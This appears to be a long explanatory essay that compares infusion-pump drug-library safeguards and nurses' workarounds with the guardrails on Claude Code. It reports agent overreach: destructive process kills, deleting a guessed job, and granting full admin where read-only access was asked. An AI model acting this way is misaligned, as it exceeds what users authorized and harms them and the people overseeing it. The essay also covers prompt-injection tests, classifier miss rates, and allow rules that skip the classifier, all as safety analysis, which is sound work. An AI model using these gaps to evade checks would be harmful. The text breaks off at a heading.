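The library often lacks what the patient needs. Nurses whom Melton and colleagues asked about basic mode said the library offered few of the many intravenous fluids their unit used. Carrington-Hahn and colleagues cite an observational study in which nurses did not use the DERS for 8% of medications. Most of these were maintenance fluids, and the researchers recorded no harm. Bypass on this scale is less serious than it sounds, but a nurse who uses basic mode every day for fluids may also use it for a more dangerous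 drug.

Hospitals can't simply remove basic mode, because some treatments will always be missing from the library. At Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, these included newer antibiotics for septic shock. A nurse there calculated the dose and another nurse, a doctor or a pharmacist checked it, according to *Stop 'smart pump' medication errors* (2007). The second check replaces some of the protection lost outside the library.

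Basic mode is also quicker, because the nurse skips the library's menus and enters only a flow rate and a volume. The Joint Commission lists confusing navigation and switching between several screens among the barriers to using the DERS. *How Can We Tell How "Smart" Our Infusion Pumps Are?*, from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, also lists outdated interfaces and the ease of opting out. On a pump that starts in basic mode, the nurse must take extra steps to get any protection.

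These extra steps matter most when staff are in a hurry. PSNet's *Organizational, Cultural, and Psychological Determinants of Smart Infusion Pump Work Arounds* (2017) summarizes interviews with nurses in three US health systems. The nurses liked smart pumps overall but sometimes worked around them, more often because of time pressure or poor training than because a drug was missing.

Other nurses bypass the drug library because they don't trust its limits. In another study that Carrington-Hahn and colleagues cite, nurses did this for 34% of secondary infusions, which are smaller doses that run through the same line as a main infusion. They thought errors were unlikely and the limits too restrictive, and some hoped to avoid alert fatigue. A nurse who bypasses the library to avoid unnecessary alerts also loses the protection of its useful limits.

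Dividing the drug library more finely doesn't seem to discourage nurses from using it. *Intravenous Smart Pump Drug Library Compliance*, a study of 44 hospitals, found higher compliance where libraries had more profiles (separate sections for different care areas). Finer divisions may make the right drug easier to find, or hospitals that take more care over their libraries may also do more to promote them. Compliance also varied with the type of pump.

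### Two overdoses outside the limits

*Stop 'smart pump' medication errors* describes a 19-year-old woman who came to an emergency department short of breath after a cesarean. Doctors suspected a blood clot in her lungs and ordered 5,000 units of heparin at once, followed by 1,000 units an hour. The infusion should have run at 20 milliliters an hour. The nurse used the pump's standard mode, which bypassed the heparin limits, and set it to 1,000 milliliters an hour, 50 times the correct rate.

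The patient received more than 17,000 units in less than an hour before staff discovered the error. She did not bleed, but her blood took 240 seconds to clot in a test, when about 30 is normal, and still took 148 seconds two hours later.

Leaving the library let this error through and probably helped cause it. If the library entry used units per hour for heparin, like the order, the nurse could have correctly entered 1,000. Standard mode required milliliters per hour, so the nurse needed to convert the order but entered 1,000 unchanged.

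In the other case, the nurse may not have known that she had left the drug library. According to NursingCenter (2018), she meant to give dexmedetomidine, a sedative, and selected "Guardrail Drugs", the menu that leads to the library. She then chose "DRUG CALC", a dose calculator, instead of the drug. Users can reach the calculator only through that menu, but the calculator applies no dose limits, and nothing on the screen indicated this.

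She also had to choose a unit of time in the calculator, and she selected minutes instead of hours. The pump ran for several hours at 148 milliliters an hour instead of 2.5, about 60 times too fast, but the patient was unharmed.

A pump that started in library mode might have kept the first nurse within the limits, but it wouldn't have helped the second, who went through the library menu anyway. She needed a clear sign that the limits were off, or a calculator with its own limits.

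### Bypass mode and broad allow rules

Many developers also work outside an AI agent's checks. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and that 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to a computer).

The 25% isn't directly comparable with Cincinnati's 13%, because one session can contain hundreds of tool calls. Some sessions may have run in isolated containers, where Anthropic considers bypass mode acceptable, but the company doesn't say how many.

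Allow rules, which let some shell commands run without a prompt, are a less obvious way around the limits. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs other code, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost anything. If they are percentages of rule writers, about half of them did, or 24% of all users.

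A rule such as `Bash(python:*)` names only one program, but Python code can delete files, send data over the network or run any other command. Anthropic therefore considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything. They have the same flaw as the pump's calculator. A developer in Manual mode still sees prompts for other commands and may feel protected, while the agent can do nearly anything through Python without asking.

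Developers and nurses also work outside the limits for similar reasons. A sandbox would spare developers many of the permission prompts that lead them to use bypass mode, but Anthropic notes that each new capability has to be configured and that tasks needing the network or the host machine break the isolation. A developer whose task doesn't fit the sandbox is in much the same position as a nurse whose fluid isn't in the pump's library.

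Developers can also get around Claude Code's `hard_deny` list by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules so that the commands they would let through go to the action classifier. Those rules apply again as soon as the developer switches to another mode. A developer who switches to Manual mode to approve a single upload may therefore let the agent run any Python code with neither a classifier check nor a prompt, much as the nurse who needed 0.9 micrograms of noradrenaline lost the protection of every other limit.

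How much danger this adds depends partly on the model. Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The test had 72 scenarios, each run ten times:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without review | Attacks that succeeded with automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |
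| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average | None |

Codex users who chose full access gave up a lot of protection in this test, but Claude Code users gave up very little. Anthropic paid for the test, and the attacks were originally optimized against an older Claude model, so the comparison between the two companies deserves some caution. Comparing modes of the same product is more reliable.

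The test also covers only outside attacks, but an agent can do serious damage by mistake. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran, a check that bypass mode doesn't have.

### Which remedies have evidence

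Filling gaps in the library has the best evidence. *Optimizing the Use of Dose Error Reduction Software on Intravenous Infusion Pumps* (Hughes, Cole and colleagues, 2024) describes a pediatric hospital that updated its library, trained staff and gave each unit its compliance figures. *Pharmacy-driven performance improvement initiative to increase compliance* (Abboudi, Baron and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effort at a large urban medical center. *ISMP, TJC Urge Safer Smart Pump Practices* (Wild, 2021) covers a project at AdventHealth, a Florida hospital group, that combined library improvements and training with a change to the pump's menu.

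| Project | Library compliance before | After | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 46% | 78% | 25 months |
| Abboudi and colleagues | 77% | 83% | About 2 years |
| AdventHealth | 70.2% | 94.1% | 2 months |

Each project changed several things and compared hospitals with their own earlier results, so it's hard to say how much each change contributed, but PSNet (2024), summarizing Hughes and colleagues' project, credits the library update with the largest gain. Alerts also fell from 15.9 per 100 infusions to 6.4 after the first round of changes, and eventually to 3.9. That would have given nurses fewer reasons to bypass the library, although looser limits could also have missed more errors.

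Abboudi and colleagues had the most success with a tool that let staff report library problems from the medication record. Library use at their hospital rose six points to 83%, short of the 95% goal, but staff used the library for about 109,000 more infusions a year as a result. At that rate, the 17% still given outside the library would be around 300,000 infusions a year.

The evidence for training alone is weaker. In the units that Carrington-Hahn and colleagues studied, compliance was already too high for training to raise it much, and nurses' survey answers did not improve significantly. *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control* summarizes a 2018 study by Schnock that tested an intervention to reduce infusion errors. Staff failed to use the smart pump or its library in 11.7% of cases before the intervention and 11.4% after it.

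Making the protected mode the default is easy to justify, but its effect is hard to evaluate. The Joint Commission recommends pumps that go straight to library programming. The closest evidence comes from AdventHealth, which moved "no drug selected", the option to program outside the library, from the top of the menu to its alphabetical place. Stacy Carson, a medication safety officer there, told Wild that this had a big effect. She had financial ties to two pump makers, and AdventHealth's other changes could explain much of the gain. But the change cost almost nothing, and nurses who needed the option could still use it.

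Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. The change helps new users, but developers who had already chosen another default would at most see a one-time offer to switch, and nothing changed for those with a pinned default. The new default is therefore least likely to affect people who start in bypass mode. An organization can do more by setting the default centrally, as Garner Health did for its 550 employees. Anthropic did not report in its October update on the rollout whether use of bypass mode has fallen.

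The Joint Commission also wants pumps to make it obvious when they are running outside the DERS. Carrington-Hahn and colleagues asked nurses how they knew which library mode a pump was in, such as anesthesia mode. Before the training, 14 of 42 didn't know the mode and 15 looked for a banner on the display. Afterward, 12 of 32 didn't know the mode and 11 looked for a banner. The samples are small, since the units had about 630 nurses, but they suggest that many nurses would miss a banner if it were the only signal.

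A sign that a pump is running outside the library may work better if colleagues can see it too. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) describes a real-time display that showed pharmacists and nurses every infusion outside the library. Compliance reached 100% in the six intensive care units that had the display, while staff in other departments bypassed the library 34% of the time. Intensive care differs from other departments in many ways, so the display may not explain the whole gap. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, nurse leaders look for basic-mode infusions on their rounds and switch them to the library. A software company could similarly alert a developer's colleagues when an agent starts in bypass mode on a machine with access to live data.

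There is no direct evidence that suspending broad allow rules helps, because Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of auto mode with and without them. The reasoning is sound, since a classifier can't block a command that never reaches it. But the company admits that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete, so a rule for an unlisted interpreter could still let commands bypass the classifier. The classifier can also misjudge the commands it does check. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

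## Keeping the limits up to date

A dose limit can become wrong when the hospital buys a drug in a new concentration, substitutes another drug during a shortage or adopts a new treatment guideline. The pumps keep applying the old limit until someone updates the drug library.

### From pump logs to a new limit

The Joint Commission advises hospital leaders to make one team or department responsible for the library. The AAMI Foundation's *What You Need to Know About Smart Pump Compliance and Drug Libraries* (2017), a guide that a medical technology charity produced with pump manufacturers, recommends a team of pharmacists, nurses, risk managers, IT staff and anesthesia staff. Hospitals often overlook the last group, although they tend to have trouble with the library and are known for workarounds. The work divides roughly like this:

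| Step | Who is usually responsible |
|---|---|
| Collect the pump logs | A medication safety nurse or pharmacist |
| Review alerts and overrides | The library team, with staff from the wards concerned |
| Propose a change | Any clinician, or the pharmacist who maintains the library |
| Check the change | A second person, working separately from the first |
| Approve it | The hospital's medicines committee |
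| Send it to the pumps | IT and medical engineering staff |
| Activate it | On many pumps, the nurse at the bedside |

*Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* (Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat, 2023) describes how Parkview Health, a group of 11 hospitals in the US Midwest, updates its pump limits. Staff request changes through a form on the internal website, the medicines committee reviews them, and the new library goes onto a test server before it goes onto any pump in use. A nurse who specializes in pump safety produces monthly reports from the logs.

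Those logs also revealed a fault unrelated to limits. Staff complained that electronic orders no longer filled in the flow rate on the pump, but investigators at first dismissed the idea that recent software upgrades were the cause. The logs then showed more than 900 failures in two weeks, compared with 80 to 90 over the previous two months, and a closer look confirmed that the upgrades had caused them.

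ISMP's guidelines, which NursingCenter summarizes, call for hospitals to review pump data and update the library at least once a quarter. Parkview used to update quarterly and now does so every two months. Some changes are needed sooner, so the Joint Commission also recommends a rapid approval process for newly adopted drugs.

Many hospitals fall well short of this. Of the 47 people in Canada who answered Sproul and Newman's question about updates, 14 said their hospital updated the library at least quarterly and 15 said once a year or less. Canada's accreditation body lets a hospital skip a quarter if nothing needs to change, which may excuse some of those 15. But 13 of 43 respondents said their hospital never reviewed the library's quality, and those hospitals can't know whether anything needs to change. Nurses helped to introduce the library at 94% of respondents' sites but helped to maintain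 it at only 56%, so many teams lose the people who could explain why staff override a limit.

Even a hospital that studies its logs can misread them. If a drug is missing from the library, a nurse under pressure to use it may pick another entry with generous limits, such as "IV fluids". The AAMI Foundation calls these entries phantoms. They record one drug under another's name, which raises the compliance figure and hides the fact that the library lacks the drug. The foundation recommends checking pumps on the wards to see whether the drug on the screen is the one in the bag.

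A check can also find a real problem and lead to the wrong fix. *Procurement, usability and adoption of ‘smart’ infusion pumps*, a report by England's healthcare safety investigator, HSSIB, describes a hospital trust whose pharmacist had set a single fentanyl concentration for three critical care units. During testing, two senior nurses pointed out that one unit used a different concentration. The trust then abandoned the standard, so staff had to enter the concentration themselves. In November 2018, three patients each received a whole syringe of fentanyl because staff had entered the wrong concentration. One patient got about 600 micrograms instead of 25. Staff noticed quickly, and none of the three came to serious harm.

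The trust then produced a new library that standardized fentanyl. But many of the network ports that carry updates to the pumps had problems, so the safer version arrived late.

### Getting the new library onto the pumps

Hsu, DeLaurentis and colleagues (2019), in *Tracking the Progress of Wireless Infusion Pump Drug Library Updates*, followed updates to Becton Dickinson's Alaris pumps in two hospital systems. A pump must be on to receive a new library over the wireless network, and the library then stays "pending" until it is installed. On average, half the pumps finished updating within five to nine days. Pumps that stayed off longer were slower to receive the library, and heavily used pumps were quicker to install it.

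*Prevalence of wireless smart-pump drug library update delays* (DeLaurentis, Hsu and Bitan, 2018) looked for delays in two years of alerts from 49 hospitals in 12 health systems, all using the same brand of pump. It counted the days between the replacement of a library and the last alert from the old version. Eleven of the 12 systems had delays, with medians from 22 to 192 days, and the longest delay was 661 days.

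Those figures describe the slowest pumps. A single pump that spent most of two years in a storeroom could account for the 661 days, even if the rest of the hospital updated within a week. But the study counted a pump with an old library only if the pump raised an alert, so some delays were probably longer than the study could detect.

*Unintended Patient Safety Risks* (Hsu, Delaurentis and colleagues, 2019) covers three hospitals in one health system that released 25 library updates in two years, an average of one every 28.8 days. After a release, it took at least 6 days for half the pumps to be updated and at least 15 days for 80%. The share of infusions affected matters more for patient risk, and in each hospital staff programmed at least 16% of infusions with an outdated library.

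The update times alone would lead one to expect a figure of about that size. At least half the pumps were out of date for the first 6 days, and at least a fifth for the next 9. Averaged over 28.8 days, that is

(6 × 50% + 9 × 20%) ÷ 28.8 ≈ 17%

With quarterly updates and the same delays, the figure would be about 5%, but that doesn't make quarterly updates safer. If someone discovers a bad limit at a random point in the cycle, the correction waits an average of 14 days for a monthly release and about 46 days for a quarterly one before any pump begins to download it.

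An old library does no harm if the limit in question hasn't changed. If the hospital has raised the limit, a pump with the old library gives a warning that the new library would not. Hsu and colleagues put the share of these false alerts at 18%, 24.4% and 27% in the three hospitals. If the hospital has lowered the limit, the pump gives no warning when it should. Hsu and colleagues found only two cases of this with high-risk drugs in two years, one with the anesthetic propofol and one with potassium chloride. There may have been so few because the hospitals raised limits more often than they lowered them.

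Nurses often don't know that a pump's drug library may be out of date. *Stakeholder perceptions of smart infusion pumps and drug library updates* (2019) reports a survey of 778 staff, about 90% of them nurses, in five Indiana health systems. Only 18% knew that a pump that was on might not have the latest library, and fewer than 10% could identify the steps in an update. More than a third were unsure whether their hospital updated its libraries routinely. The study attributes these gaps largely to the pump, which installs updates in two steps, makes the current version hard to find and doesn't clearly show that an update is pending.

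Hospitals can speed up library updates, but the last few pumps are hard to reach. At Parkview, 75% of pumps typically have the new library within 72 hours, and staff then look for the rest in storage units, in ambulances and off site. Parkview uses a different manufacturer's pumps, so its better figures may be due as much to the equipment as to the staff. The Joint Commission advises hospitals to set aside any pump that missed an update until it has the new library. *Optimizing the Smart Pump Drug Library Update Process* (Olson and Bouchard, 2024) reports that the University of Wisconsin's hospital system improved its activation rates but still struggled to update every pump promptly after a scheduled release.

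Several versions of a library can be in use at once, so HSSIB wants hospitals to formally control the versions and archive old ones. Otherwise, someone investigating an overdose may not be able to tell which limits the pump was applying.

### What tuning achieves

The pediatric hospital that Hughes and colleagues studied set out in 2019 to raise library compliance from 46% to 75% by October 2022. Eight rounds of library updates, training and compliance reports raised it to 78%, while alerts fell from 15.9 to 3.9 per 100 infusions.

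The fall in alerts may be even larger than it looks. Infusions in basic mode can't raise dose alerts, so if the count covers all infusions, the rise in compliance alone should have produced about 70% more alerts. Instead, alerts fell by three-quarters. Some of the fall could have come from more accurate library entries, such as concentrations that matched what the pharmacy supplied, and some from wider limits.

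The team tracked alerts to make sure that higher compliance didn't burden nurses with more warnings. This was sensible, but the team couldn't tell from the alerts whether the new library let more errors through. If someone widens a limit and a wrong dose then falls inside it, the pump raises no alert and still counts the infusion as compliant. The number of additional errors missed is therefore unknown and may be zero.

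Walroth, Smallwood and colleagues (2018) report a similar result from Indianapolis in *Development of a standardized, citywide process for managing smart-pump drug libraries*. Six health systems there agreed on a model process for reviewing alerts and limits, and over four years alerts fell from 7.2 to 3.6 per pump per month. They call this a reduction in clinically insignificant alerts, but they counted all alerts, so it is unclear whether the ones that disappeared were insignificant.

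Finding out why nurses override a limit helps before changing it. An article in Pharmacy Purchasing & Products describes a hospital where nurses frequently overrode the soft limits for antibiotics. Staff traced the overrides to IV bags that held more fluid than their nominal volume. The hospital adjusted the limits and changed how the pharmacy prepared the bags. It would not have made the second change if it had looked only at the override rate.

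### Why the override rate is a poor guide

The AAMI Foundation suggests comparing how often users override a drug's alerts with how often they reprogram the pump. If they override 98% of the alerts, they ignore 49 for every one they act on, and the foundation considers that library entry relatively ineffective. As a group, rate-change alerts on Baxter's pumps are close to that level, with an average override rate of 97.8%. Souza and colleagues recommend refining such limits to remove unnecessary alerts, although they had no data on whether the overrides were appropriate or whether changes to a library had helped.

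The foundation also advises hospitals to ask clinicians why they override limits, since the clinicians may need training rather than a new limit. A busy committee could easily skip that step and widen any limit that nurses override often enough. Common practice would then become the standard, whether or not it was safe. In the English trusts, for example, a limit based on staff habits would have let staff give phenytoin four times too fast.

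The rule would also reward inattention. It would treat the hypothetical Wards A and B alike, although only Ward B's nurses were ignoring the alerts. Widening Ward B's limits would lower the alert count without making patients safer, because it would remove some of the warnings about errors that the nurses were already missing.

The override rate may not fall once the limit is wider. The remaining alerts may be for patients who need very high doses, like the dying patients in Cincinnati, so nurses may keep overriding almost all of them. Suppose a hospital starts with Helsinki's fentanyl limit of 2.2 micrograms per kilogram per hour and raises it by 20% after every quarter in which nurses override more than 90% of alerts. After four increases, the limit is about 4.6. The pump would then give no alert if a nurse accidentally entered double any usual dose, or five times the lowest usual dose.

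A committee can avoid some of this by counting patients as well as alerts, so that one patient with hundreds of overrides doesn't change the limit for everyone. It can also test the proposed limit on old log entries. A wider limit that would have removed 400 overrides and one correction is probably an improvement, but one that would have removed 400 overrides and 15 of the unit's 20 corrections would lose most of the current limit's known benefit. The log can't show which overrides were errors, so someone still has to check a sample against patients' records.

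### Updating an agent's guardrails

Updates are easier to distribute for AI agents than for infusion pumps. Anthropic runs its action classifier centrally, so it can update it for everyone at once. Some improvements probably also need the program on the developer's machine to supply new information, such as the state of the project's files.

Rules that developers store locally can become outdated, just as a pump's drug library can. Suppose a developer allows Claude Code to push code to a private repository without asking, and the company later makes that repository public. The classifier now checks whether a destination is public or private, but the old rule would allow the push before the classifier could check it. A hospital has a committee that is supposed to notice such changes, but a developer working alone has to remember the rule.

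Developers can also use overrides to adjust their limits, and they can do it much faster than a hospital can. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" approves one command and widens the limit at the same time, and no second person checks the decision.

Central updates also carry a risk, because a mistake reaches everyone at once. When Parkview first linked its pumps to electronic orders, unforeseen server settings stopped the link from working. The hospital group then began to introduce it a few departments at a time, which let staff fix faults before they spread. The company that maintains a classifier can also release changes gradually, and it can run a regression test to check whether a change has broken something that used to work.

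Anthropic reported a test of this kind in August 2026. Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, along with recommendations. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo tested the new version on a separate set that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

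The unseen attacks are the better evidence, because Anthropic couldn't have tailored the repair to them. The 2% also matters more than it sounds, because it applies to the attacks the old classifier caught, a much larger group than those it missed. If the old classifier missed 120 of 1,000 unseen attacks, the new one would catch 60 of those but miss about 18 of the other 880, for a total of 78 misses. If the old classifier missed only 40, the new one would catch 20 of those but miss about 19 of the others, which is almost no gain. As a classifier improves, its developer therefore has to check each repair more closely for newly missed attacks.

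Some of the changes in both directions may be chance, because a model can classify the same command differently on different runs. Running the old version twice on the same attacks would show how much. Apollo also designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, so, as Anthropic points out, 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use. Anthropic doesn't say whether the repair made the classifier block more harmless commands, the equivalent of the extra alerts that hospitals try to avoid.

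The hospital tuning projects have the opposite gap, because they counted alerts but not the errors that the new limits no longer caught. A hospital could check for these by programming the same deliberate errors into two test pumps, one with the old drug library and one with the new. The Helsinki team covered four drugs with 226 programmings, so a hospital could reasonably run a test of this size whenever it changes the limits for a few high-risk drugs.

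## Checking an action against what was ordered

A dose limit can flag a dose that is unusual for a drug, but not a usual dose that is wrong for the patient. Under Helsinki's fentanyl limit of 2.2 micrograms per kilogram per hour, for example, a baby who should get 0.5 could get 1.5 without a warning. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a panel of hospital pharmacists and informatics specialists, reports that hospitals often accept this gap to reduce alarms.

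The doctor orders the dose in the patient's electronic health record. If the record sends the order to the pump, the nurse no longer has to type the dose.

### How an order reaches the pump

ECRI's *What Is Infusion Pump Integration, and Which Models Offer It?* (2020) describes integration as an electronic link between a pump channel, a patient and a medication order. The doctor enters the order and a pharmacist verifies it. At the bedside, the nurse scans the patient's wristband, the bag and the pump channel. The electronic health record then sends the drug, concentration, dose, rate and weight to the pump, which matches them to an entry in the drug library and applies the usual limits. The nurse checks the screen against the order and starts the infusion. In a two-way system, the pump also reports what it delivers, and the nurse reviews these figures before they enter the record.

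According to the Joint Commission, every infusion programmed this way has a matching library entry, so the nurse can't end up in basic mode by accident. But Mamdani and colleagues report that only 9 to 15% of US hospitals had linked their pumps by 2021.

A linked order and a dose limit deal with different errors. In these examples, the baby should get fentanyl at 0.5:

| Error | Dose limit of 2.2 | Linked order |
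|---|---|---|
| Nurse misreads the order as 1.5 | No alert | Prevents the error |
| Nurse misplaces a decimal point and enters 5 | Alert | Prevents the error |
| Doctor orders 5 | Alert | Copies the error |
| Doctor orders 1.5 | No alert | Copies the error |
| Nurse picks up another patient's bag | No alert if the dose is usual | The scan reveals it |
| Bag doesn't contain what its label states | No alert | Doesn't reveal it |

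Linked pumps still need dose limits in case the order itself is wrong. Of the six decimal-point errors in Helsinki's incident reports, three were in the order, so a link would have copied them to the pump.

### What changed when hospitals linked their pumps

The best-known figures come from a 2013 ECRI estimate. As the Joint Commission reports it, the DERS could have prevented 28% of infusion errors, and linking pumps to the record could have averted 75% of the reported problems. *Evaluating the Impact of Smart Infusion Pump Interoperability* (Borrelli, Lucaci and colleagues, 2025) attributes 28% to drug libraries and a further 47% to the link, so the 75% seems to be the total for both. Because it is an estimate, it doesn't show how many problems the technology actually prevented.

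Most mismatches between an infusion and its order are minor. For *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, observers checked 2,008 infusions in 16 English hospital trusts against the orders and local policy. They found errors in 11.5% of the infusions and potentially harmful errors in 1.1%.

*The Impact of Smart Pump Interoperability on Errors in Intravenous Infusion Administrations* (Skog, Rafie and colleagues, 2022) reports the same kind of comparison before and after three San Diego hospitals linked their pumps. Two pharmacists and a nurse checked 350 running infusions in 2017 and 367 about a year after the change. Becton Dickinson funded the study.

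| Errors per 100 infusions | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 114.6 | 96.5 | 0.02 |
| Labeling errors | 68.3 | 59.9 | 0.16 |
| Administration errors | 41.1 | 32.4 | 0.12 |
| Wrong rate | 3.7 | 2.7 | 0.46 |
| Wrong dose | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.53 |
| Errors with high-risk drugs | 12.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 |

Errors of all kinds fell by 16% with the link, and about 60% of them concerned labels. Skog and colleagues conclude that the link reduced administration errors by 16%, but those fell by 21%, which could be chance. Wrong rates and wrong doses, the errors a link should affect most directly, fell only from 21 to 16 in total. Expired medicines fell from 11 to 2, although a link can't prevent that error, so staff had probably become more careful in other ways too.

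The reported fall in errors with high-risk drugs is more encouraging but easy to misread. Of the 25 such errors after the change, 21 (84%) involved manual programming and four (16%) involved automatic programming. Borrelli and colleagues write that automatic programming cut these errors from 84% to 16%, but both percentages are shares of the same 25 errors.

A better comparison divides the errors by the number of infusions in each group. After the change, observers found 9 wrong rates or doses in 111 manually programmed infusions (8.1 per 100) and 7 in 256 automatically programmed ones (2.7 per 100). This suggests the link helps when nurses use it, though they may have programmed the more complicated infusions by hand. For example, drugs with several uses still required a manual choice from the library.

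VanHorn, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the Effect of Smart Pump Interoperability on Infusion Errors*, studied a much larger set of pump records from a children's hospital and a smaller center in the same health system. They compared six months in 2020 with six months in 2022, after the system had linked its pumps:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Infusions | 143,997 | 165,343 |
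| Alerts | 32,422 | 8,335 |
| Overrides | 23,751 | 5,885 |
| Override rate | 73% | 71% |
| Overrides in under two seconds | 14,602 | 3,445 |
| Attempts that could have caused severe harm | 657 | 69 |

Alerts fell from 22.5 to 5.0 per 100 infusions, while the override rate, a poor guide here too, barely changed.

Some of the errors that disappeared would have caused 100-fold overdoses, because nurses had programmed short infusions of pantoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, as continuous ones. But the health system had introduced these pumps only about four months before the first period began, so nurses may have made fewer errors in 2022 partly because they had more practice. The alert counts also leave out doses that were within the limits but differed from the order, which linking is meant to prevent.

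Borrelli and colleagues, who work for Becton Dickinson, also summarize a study of an Australian intensive care unit. A pharmacist there found unintended discrepancies in 360 of 1,727 infusions (20.8%) before the link was introduced and 30 of 1,505 (2.0%) afterward. The discrepancies included wrong start and end times, so we can't tell from the drop how many dangerous doses the link prevented.

With a one-way link, which only sends data from the pump to the record, the nurse still programs each dose. In an Irish children's intensive care unit with such a link, a pharmacist checked 1,023 infusions against their orders and found 16 programming errors (1.6%). In one case, a baby received morphine at 40 micrograms per kilogram instead of 10. The link may not explain the low error rate, because the unit had no earlier period for comparison and its staff already used the drug library for nearly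 every infusion it covered.

*Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* (Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues, 2026) found five studies of linked pumps that met its criteria. All five were before-and-after comparisons with no control group, and the reviewers rated each at serious risk of bias. Linking pumps probably reduces programming errors, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

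### Errors that remain after linking

A link copies an order even when the order is wrong. At the hospital that VanHorn and colleagues studied, the record filled in a default duration of 30 minutes for albumin, a protein solution. Doctors were not used to entering a duration, and some left the default in place. For children with nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disease, doctors meant the infusion to take more than two hours, so the default made it run more than four times as fast as intended.

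The order can also become outdated during treatment. The link sets the first rate, but nurses make later changes by hand. If nobody records a change, the pump may return to an old dose when the nurse replaces the bag. VanHorn and colleagues describe infusions that restarted near the bottom of the dose range after patients left the operating room, even though some of those patients had been on higher doses.

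Staff also sometimes used the pediatric library for the anesthetic propofol when they needed the anesthesia library. The two libraries use different units (milligrams per kilogram per hour and micrograms per kilogram per minute), so the pump ran at the wrong rate. After the change, staff filed six reports of paused infusions that nobody had restarted, compared with none before.

Even an up-to-date order can be wrong for the patient. Mamdani and colleagues note that pumps often have no access to laboratory results or medical history. In the earlier example, the patient's vancomycin level is already critically high, but a linked pump would still accept the standard 1-gram dose if the doctor had ordered it.

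### How Anthropic's classifier checks for authorization

For an AI agent, the closest thing to an order is what the user has typed. In March 2026, Anthropic explained how Claude Code's action classifier compares the agent's tool calls with the user's messages. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without going through the classifier. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results.

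Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, for instance by claiming that a branch belongs to the user. It leaves out tool results to protect the classifier from prompt injection. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the classifier worse at stopping actions that went too far. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly requested, because it had no user messages to compare them with.

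Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent listed the jobs, picked the one whose name seemed the closest match and tried to delete it. Anthropic designed the classifier to block this because the user might have meant another job, and the one the agent chose might have belonged to someone else. It is as if a nurse received an order to stop an infusion that didn't name the patient, and guessed which patient was meant.

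If the user never mentioned job "abc123", the classifier can't determine without tool results whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up, so it may block a correct cancellation as well as a mistaken one. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts directly, such as the state of a project's files before a command that could discard unsaved changes.

Sometimes the request alone is enough to show that an action doesn't match what was ordered. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and the classifier stopped it.

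### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. Anthropic measured both kinds of error:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls by staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
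| Overreaching actions missed, of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, of 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release an action that the filter flagged but can't block one that the filter allowed. If nearly all 10,000 tool calls were harmless, the second stage reduced the number wrongly blocked from about 850 to about 40. But it also released some of the dangerous actions that the filter had flagged.

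The 17% is very uncertain. Anthropic doesn't give the count, but it must be about 9 of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several runs. The 6.6% may also be too low, because Anthropic tuned the filter using the same 52 cases.

The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside test of deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed a much larger share.

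In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier misread consent, as described earlier. For instance, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), the classifier took this as permission for a force push. It also treated approval of one action as covering a later, similar one. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

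A hospital's linked pump avoids this problem because it can check whether a dose of 1.5 matches the order without interpreting it.

### Why a request is not an order

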